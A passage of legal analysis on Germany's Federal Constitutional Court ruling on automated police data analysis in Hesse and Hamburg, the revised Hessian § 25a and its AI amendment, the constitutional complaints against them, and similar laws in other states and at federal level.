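The two-step test could not make the law constitutional, because § 25a did not contain it and the test did not require an identifiable danger. But the Court did not reject the test in principle. The test could be a starting point for a lower threshold if parliament wrote it into a new law that limited data and methods enough to allow such a threshold. The Court built on the test when it set the temporary conditions for Hesse.

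#### Preparatory offences

The list of offences was also a problem because it included offences that the law punishes at the preparatory stage, before anyone is in specific danger. Police who act because they expect such an offence are two steps away from any harm, because they are predicting an act of preparation that might later lead to an attack. The judges allowed legislators to refer to these offences only if the law also requires, in each case, at least an identifiable danger to the interest that the offence is meant to protect, and neither law included this requirement.

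#### A missed way out for Hamburg

Another provision of Hamburg's act, § 11, might have narrowed the power in § 49. It allowed the police to process personal data to prevent crimes only if facts suggested that the person concerned would commit offences in the future. The judges thought this could conceivably be read as a minimum condition for every such use of data. But Hamburg maintained at the hearing that § 49 was a special rule to which the condition did not apply. The judges respected this as the legislator's decision, so they could not rely on § 11 to uphold § 49.

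### A similar law that passed

The federal Counter-Terrorism Database Act shows that a data-mining power for preventing crimes can be constitutional. The act governs a joint database of police authorities and intelligence services. Its § 6a, in force since 2015, permits "extended use" of the data, which it describes in almost the same words as the laws in Hesse and Hamburg. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the provision on prosecuting terrorist offences but upheld § 6a(3), which covers preventing them. The federal government had told the judges that no authority had yet started a project under § 6a.

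The conditions in § 6a(3) are much stricter than those in Hesse and Hamburg. The authority must be working on a specific project to prevent certain serious offences of international terrorism, and facts must justify the assumption that someone will commit such an offence. The extended use must also be necessary to clarify "further circumstances of the individual case". The Federal Constitutional Court reads these words to mean that the authority must already recognise what type of event is coming, or that a particular person's conduct makes it specifically probable that they will commit terrorist offences in the near future.

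The judges interpreted the federal law as requiring an identifiable danger but refused to read the two states' laws that way, because the wording differed. A requirement to clarify *further* circumstances implies that the authority already knows something about a particular threat, while "justified individual cases" does not imply this. The federal database was also more limited, containing only data from counter-terrorism work.

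### An illustration: a series of armed robberies

An invented case shows how the choice of statute affects police work. A masked robber has held up three petrol stations at gunpoint within two months, at irregular intervals. Witnesses at two of them saw a grey van. Detectives have no suspect and think another robbery is possible, but they cannot say when or where. In this example, armed robbery is on the police law's list of offences.

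Under a broad law without a real threshold, officers could search everything on the platform. The software might pick out a courier who drives a grey van, once reported a theft near the first petrol station and had a minor traffic accident near the third. It could rate the courier as a likely robber, and the police might start watching someone they knew only as a theft victim and a driver in an accident.

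Now suppose the state keeps the broad data and methods but adds the threshold the constitution requires. The police expect a certain type of life-threatening crime, but they cannot foresee when it will happen and have nobody to aim the analysis at. They would have to wait and rely on other investigative work. If a witness then reports that an acquaintance owns a pistol and plans to rob a petrol station this weekend, the police could search the platform for that person's contacts and vehicles.

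A narrow law could let them begin earlier. It might cover only records of people suspected of serious violent crimes and of their close contacts, exclude data from intrusive surveillance, rule out self-learning systems and limit the software to showing matches for search terms an officer enters. Its threshold could be a suspected robbery and specific reasons to expect another. The three robberies, with their common pattern, might meet both conditions. An officer would explain in writing why these records could help prevent a fourth robbery, then search them for grey vans.

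The courier would not appear in the results, because the search would exclude reports of thefts and traffic accidents. But the police could also miss a useful lead, such as a resident's complaint about a grey van parked outside a petrol station for several nights. It is also uncertain whether the Court would accept this law, since it did not decide how narrow the data and methods must be before a test like Hesse's is enough.

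## The interim order for Hesse and the laws passed since

The Federal Constitutional Court normally declares an unconstitutional statute void. It can instead declare the statute merely incompatible with the constitution and let it apply for a transitional period. It does so if the state would otherwise lose the legal basis for protecting exceptionally significant public interests, and if these interests justify the burden on fundamental rights in the meantime. The court declared Hamburg's crime-prevention power void and Hesse's incompatible.

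The two provisions had the same flaw, but the Federal Constitutional Court treated them differently because of how the police used them. Hamburg had never applied its provision, and the judges saw no sign that its police meant to do so in the short or medium term. In Hesse, the power was important for everyday preventive work. The court also took into account that the Hessian police had not used the power's more far-reaching possibilities. The judges had not counted this in the state's favour when they assessed the severity of the interference.

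### The interim conditions

Hesse's crime-prevention power remained in force until the state passed a new law, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Until then, the police could use it only under the following conditions:

- Sufficiently specific facts had to support the suspicion that someone had already committed a particularly serious offence listed in § 100b(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure. These are the offences for which investigators may secretly search a computer remotely. The original law had referred to the longer list for telephone tapping.
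- The particular circumstances of that suspicion had to suggest that similar offences would follow and endanger people's life and limb, or the existence or security of the Federation or a state.
- In each case, the police had to confirm in writing that these conditions existed and that the data they used was specifically suited to preventing the expected offence.
- They had to ensure that they used no information from bugged homes, remote searches, telephone tapping, traffic data retrieval, longer observations, undercover investigators, confidential informants or similarly serious interferences.

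The judges based these conditions on the two-step test that Hesse had described at the hearing, but made it stricter. The police could no longer assume that every offence in a certain field of crime would lead to further offences, or that any record on the platform might be useful.

The order was stricter than the rules for a permanent law because it excluded data from telephone tapping, which a permanent law may admit if there is a specific lead. But it was more lenient about when the police could use the power. The judges had found that such a broad power requires an identifiable danger, yet they let the police use it for a few months without one. They also stated that the order's conditions did not predetermine the new law. A state that copied those conditions into a permanent statute without limiting data and methods could not rely on the order to defend it.

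### Hesse's new § 25a

Hesse's parliament passed a new § 25a on 29 June 2023, and it took effect on 12 July, so the interim conditions applied for just under five months. The governing parties, the conservative CDU and the Greens, had added the text to another security bill at short notice. The Humanistische Union, one of the groups behind the first complaint, argued in its open letter *Offener Brief an die Abgeordneten des Hessischen Landtags* that this fast-track procedure was undemocratic because it left civil society no opportunity to comment.

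The police union GdP-Hessen was pleased with the result. In *Sicherheitspaket stärkt Polizei und Opferschutz* (2023), its chair Jens Mohrherr argued that the police must not face unnecessary hurdles when fighting the most serious crime. The union added that the new legal tools had to withstand review by the highest court.

That review began a year later. On 21 June 2024, GFF's lawyer Tobias Singelnstein filed a second constitutional complaint (1 BvR 1557/24) for six people, some of them activists or football fans who had often come into contact with the police. As Singelnstein (2024), in *Verfassungsbeschwerde*, explains, the parliament wanted to secure the continued use of hessenDATA. The new section separates two steps. The police first merge data on a platform and then analyse it, for which they need one of three grounds:

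- a danger in the ordinary sense
- facts suggesting that someone will commit offences of considerable significance within a foreseeable time and in a way that is specific at least in type
- the prevention of serious or especially serious offences

The second ground is new and adopts much of the Court's definition of an identifiable danger. But it covers offences of considerable significance, which the law defines in a long list. The Court requires a particularly weighty interest to be at stake if the interference is serious. The third ground is meant to apply even earlier. Both grounds are therefore valid only if the law limits data and methods enough to make the interference less serious.

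| The Court's demand | Hesse's § 25a |
|---|---|
| Specified datasets | A list of seven: case management data, case files, police information systems, traffic data, telecommunications data, data from seized items and data from police information exchange |
| No data from bugged homes or remote searches | Both excluded |
| Limits on other intrusive data | Data from telephone tapping allowed; traffic data excluded under one of the three grounds and normally stored for two years |
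| Fewer uninvolved people (optional) | Case management data on "uninvolved" people excluded by the wording |
| Restricted access | More users for less data and fewer users for more data, with details in an administrative rule |
| Labelled or separated data | A scheme for categorising and labelling data, also in an administrative rule |
| Limited methods | Manual start, targeted search terms linked to a specific occasion, no direct internet connection; until February 2025 also a fixed sequence of steps defined by humans |
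| Written reasons and oversight | Logging, a duty to give reasons and random checks by the police's own data protection officer |

On paper, Hesse responded to most of the judgment, but the complaint describes the changes as a "wordy sham restriction", a phrase Singelnstein took from a legal commentary by Michael Bäuerle. The listed datasets are broad categories that can each contain many kinds of data, and according to the complaint, the law does not limit the total amount. Officers can also add data from the internet by hand, although the platform must not be connected to it.

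The effect of excluding uninvolved people depends on how the police define them. If the police still treat everyone with an entry as involved, as the interior ministry did at the 2022 hearing, the exclusion removes hardly anyone. The storage period for traffic data also changes little, since the platform already gave access to two years of radio cell queries before the judgment.

Another objection is that Hesse's parliament left the access scheme, the labelling scheme and the required content of the written reasons largely to an administrative rule. Singelnstein considers this far more delegation than the Court permitted and wants the judges to clarify the point for other states too. The complaint also criticises the inclusion of preparatory offences, which had already been a problem in the old law.

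The Court never required parliament to write every access right into the statute, and it set no maximum number of datasets, so the complaint's objections on those points are weaker. Its case on methods is stronger, because an administrative rule cannot replace basic limits that are missing from the statute.

### The AI amendment of December 2024

In December 2024 Hesse's parliament removed one of the few limits on methods, the 2023 law's requirement for a rule-based sequence of analysis and processing steps defined by humans. The change took effect on 2 February 2025.

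In an application to Hesse's State Court, the state's constitutional court, the law firm Brock Müller Ziegenbein (2025) describes how this happened. The CDU and its new coalition partner, the Social Democratic SPD, had introduced a security bill in October 2024, and experts commented on it at a public hearing in November. On 5 December the coalition tabled an amendment that deleted the restriction and also allowed AI in video surveillance. The opposition requested another hearing, but the coalition voted the request down in committee on 10 December, and the parliament passed the bill two days later.

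According to the official reasons for the amendment, AI was to help the police merge different data formats faster, identify networks of offenders, find leads in unstructured data and simplify complex analyses. The coalition had agreed in 2023 to expand hessenDATA with AI. The official reasons also stated that the police would use AI as defined in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and within the Act's limits. They did not discuss the 2023 judgment's requirements for AI, although that judgment had concerned an earlier version of the same section.

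The Greens, who had helped pass the 2023 version and were now in opposition, filed the application in June 2025. They argue that the EU act applies alongside the constitution and cannot replace its requirements. In their view, people cannot tell from the new § 25a how far the police may use AI, because the parliament deleted a restriction without writing an express permission with its own conditions. It is also unclear whether the change was meant to legalise software already in use or to allow a new version.

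The Greens' most direct argument concerns the third ground. Because this ground applies before an identifiable danger exists, the law must explicitly exclude self-learning systems. Hesse's law does not, and it no longer contains even the indirect limit of 2023. Hesse could reply that not all AI is self-learning and that its police might never use a self-learning system for crime prevention. But police restraint would not make up for the missing exclusion in the statute.

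The Greens also object to the use of AI under the second ground because, they say, that ground covers offences that are not serious enough. The 2023 judgment left open whether the exclusion extends to such a power.

Finally, according to the application, § 25a contains no precautions against discrimination. The law does require the police to ensure that discriminatory algorithms neither emerge nor are used, but it sets out no procedure for testing this.

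### The Chaos Computer Club's opinion

In March 2026 the Chaos Computer Club, whose representative Constanze Kurz had spoken at the 2022 hearing, sent the Federal Constitutional Court a technical opinion on GFF's second complaint. In *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) write that two systems could both comply with § 25a and yet work in fundamentally different ways. The statute does not determine how the software weighs connections, whether it may use probabilities or what counts as a match. The manufacturer and the police decide these things when they configure, train or update the system.

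The opinion also questions the value of requiring analyses to be started manually. Kurz and colleagues describe a platform that reprocesses its data in the background whenever its contents change, building a new database of connections that officers then search. On this account, much of the analysis happens before anyone enters a search term, and it covers everyone whose data the platform holds. The law requires the police to log access to the system but not the internal processing, so a data protection officer could see who ran a search but not how the software arrived at the result.

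According to Kurz and colleagues, the news programme tagesschau found in June 2025 that Hesse had not reduced the amount of data in the system after the judgment. The police had only hidden certain results from the roughly 2,000 users, while the software continued to process the underlying data. If this is correct, the restriction prevents individual officers from seeing certain results about a person, but that person's records can still influence the software's results about other people. The Court had wanted the police to identify data from serious surveillance before an analysis.

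The same journalists counted about 15,000 uses a year, or around 60 per working day. Kurz and colleagues infer from this that the police use hessenDATA for routine work, not only for the serious cases the law was written for. The count is close to the 14,000 annual cases that Hesse reported in 2022, so the new thresholds do not seem to have made searches much rarer. But one cannot tell from the count alone whether any particular search was unlawful.

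Several of the opinion's other objections concern control over the software:

- **Updates:** The police must consult the state's data protection commissioner before major changes, but it is unclear who decides whether an update is major. Even a few lines of code can change how the system works.
- **Audits:** In 2023 a Fraunhofer research institute examined Bavaria's version of the software for 430,000 euros. It assessed the system at a single point in time and could not determine how often it produced false results.
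- **Training:** The law does not restrict the use of police records to train AI. Once a model has learned from someone's data, nobody can fully remove or correct it, which undermines the right to deletion.
- **Patients:** Hessian psychiatric hospitals must notify the police before they release certain patients whom they had held as a danger to others. This information can also reach the platform.

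As a general safeguard, Hesse's law permits only methods that work reliably and are largely free of errors and discrimination. The club argues that this rules out today's large language models because they make too many mistakes and their results are hard to reproduce or explain. But it objects that the rule describes the desired result without specifying the methods.

The club has limited evidence of how the software works internally. As far as is publicly known, nobody has inspected the source code in Hesse. Palantir advertises Gotham as "AI-powered", but this does not show which functions the Hessian police have switched on, and officials told the judges in 2022 that hessenDATA used no AI. The legal point does not depend on whether the police use AI functions, because the statute now allows such functions.

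The club wants the state to use open-source software that the police can check and modify. It argues that the police now depend so heavily on Palantir that they could hardly leave even if the company broke its contract. As evidence, it cites a senior Hessian police official's warning of a "large capability gap" without Palantir's help.

### Other states

The judgment prompted Hesse and Hamburg to revise their provisions, and the Federation and other states to begin writing their own. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, notes that the Court had reviewed the information powers of the security authorities in almost three dozen earlier decisions. As in those cases, the Court in 2023 demanded improvements without rejecting automated data analysis altogether.

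Dirk Peglow, national chair of the detectives' union BDK, had urged the state interior ministers to create rules for the constitutional use of analysis systems as quickly as possible. He argued that further delay could not justify making detectives fight criminal and terrorist networks with 20-year-old methods. Like the police union in Hesse, he took the judgment as an instruction to write better laws, which is consistent with the Court's decision.

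Bavaria's police law regulates data analysis in Article 61a. GFF challenged it before the Federal Constitutional Court on 23 July 2025. In its complaint, GFF (2025) discusses, among other things, when a police law that refers to other provisions, including those of other legislatures, is still clear enough. By September 2026, two of the laws passed in response to the judgment faced constitutional complaints, according to Bäuerle.

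North Rhine-Westphalia was one of the pioneers of police data analysis, along with Hesse and Hamburg. A complaint against its provision (1 BvR 1908/22) was already before the Court when GFF filed its second Hessian complaint. The state has since adopted new rules in its police law. The news site netzpolitik.org reports that the state's data protection commissioner doubts the new rules are lawful, while the interior minister, Herbert Reul, has shown interest in alternatives to Palantir.

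A different supplier would address the concern about dependence on a foreign company but would not change the constitutional requirements. The debate in Baden-Württemberg shows how easily the two issues are confused. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), a government bill, was meant to let the police merge and search data from previously unconnected sources. The Green-CDU government went ahead with the plan. Green party members later voted by a large majority to cancel the Palantir contract at once, but the state's Green premier, Cem Özdemir, kept it. Netzpolitik.org observed that the members did not demand a fundamental change of course on data analysis itself.

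In Berlin, the main dispute is about the data pool. The city's data protection commissioner, BlnBDI (2025), objected that the draft police law let the police merge stored personal data without any preconditions and set thresholds only for the second step, analysing the merged data. The commissioner contrasted this with the rules in Hesse and Hamburg, which the draft was supposed to follow. Botta extends this objection to the existing laws. Berlin's CDU and SPD passed the law, and the Left and the Greens have asked the state's constitutional court to review it.

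Saxony has also passed a law, with votes from the CDU, the SPD and the left-wing populist BSW. In Saxony-Anhalt, experts warned the parliament that its planned rules would probably not survive a review by the Federal Constitutional Court, but the interior committee approved them unchanged.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act imposes further obligations where these systems use AI. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police analysis tools regularly count as high-risk AI under the act. The Chaos Computer Club agrees and adds that such systems must meet special standards of accuracy, robustness and security. It wants Hesse's law to state whether the police or the manufacturer must fulfil the duties of a provider, because otherwise each could blame the other for a fault.

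### The federal drafts

The state laws deal with preventing crime and averting danger, while the Code of Criminal Procedure contained no comparable power for prosecuting offences. In March 2026 the federal justice ministry proposed one (BMJV 2026). Its draft included a new § 98e on automated data analysis across criminal proceedings and a § 98d that would let investigators compare biometric data with publicly available material from the internet. A bill with both sections then reached the Bundestag, the federal parliament.

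Such a provision would give investigators a legal basis in the code for searching data to solve past crimes, so they would have less reason to present the search as prevention. The provision would also extend data analysis to a field that the 2023 judgment did not cover.

Other federal draft laws would let the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police use automated data analysis. At the end of August, Rohrbach (2026) criticised them in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* for not stopping officers from searching everyone's data to find a few suspects. The drafts also leave open how to prevent discrimination, ensure human control and give people effective legal protection. netzpolitik.org reports that GFF considers most of the government's wider security package unconstitutional.
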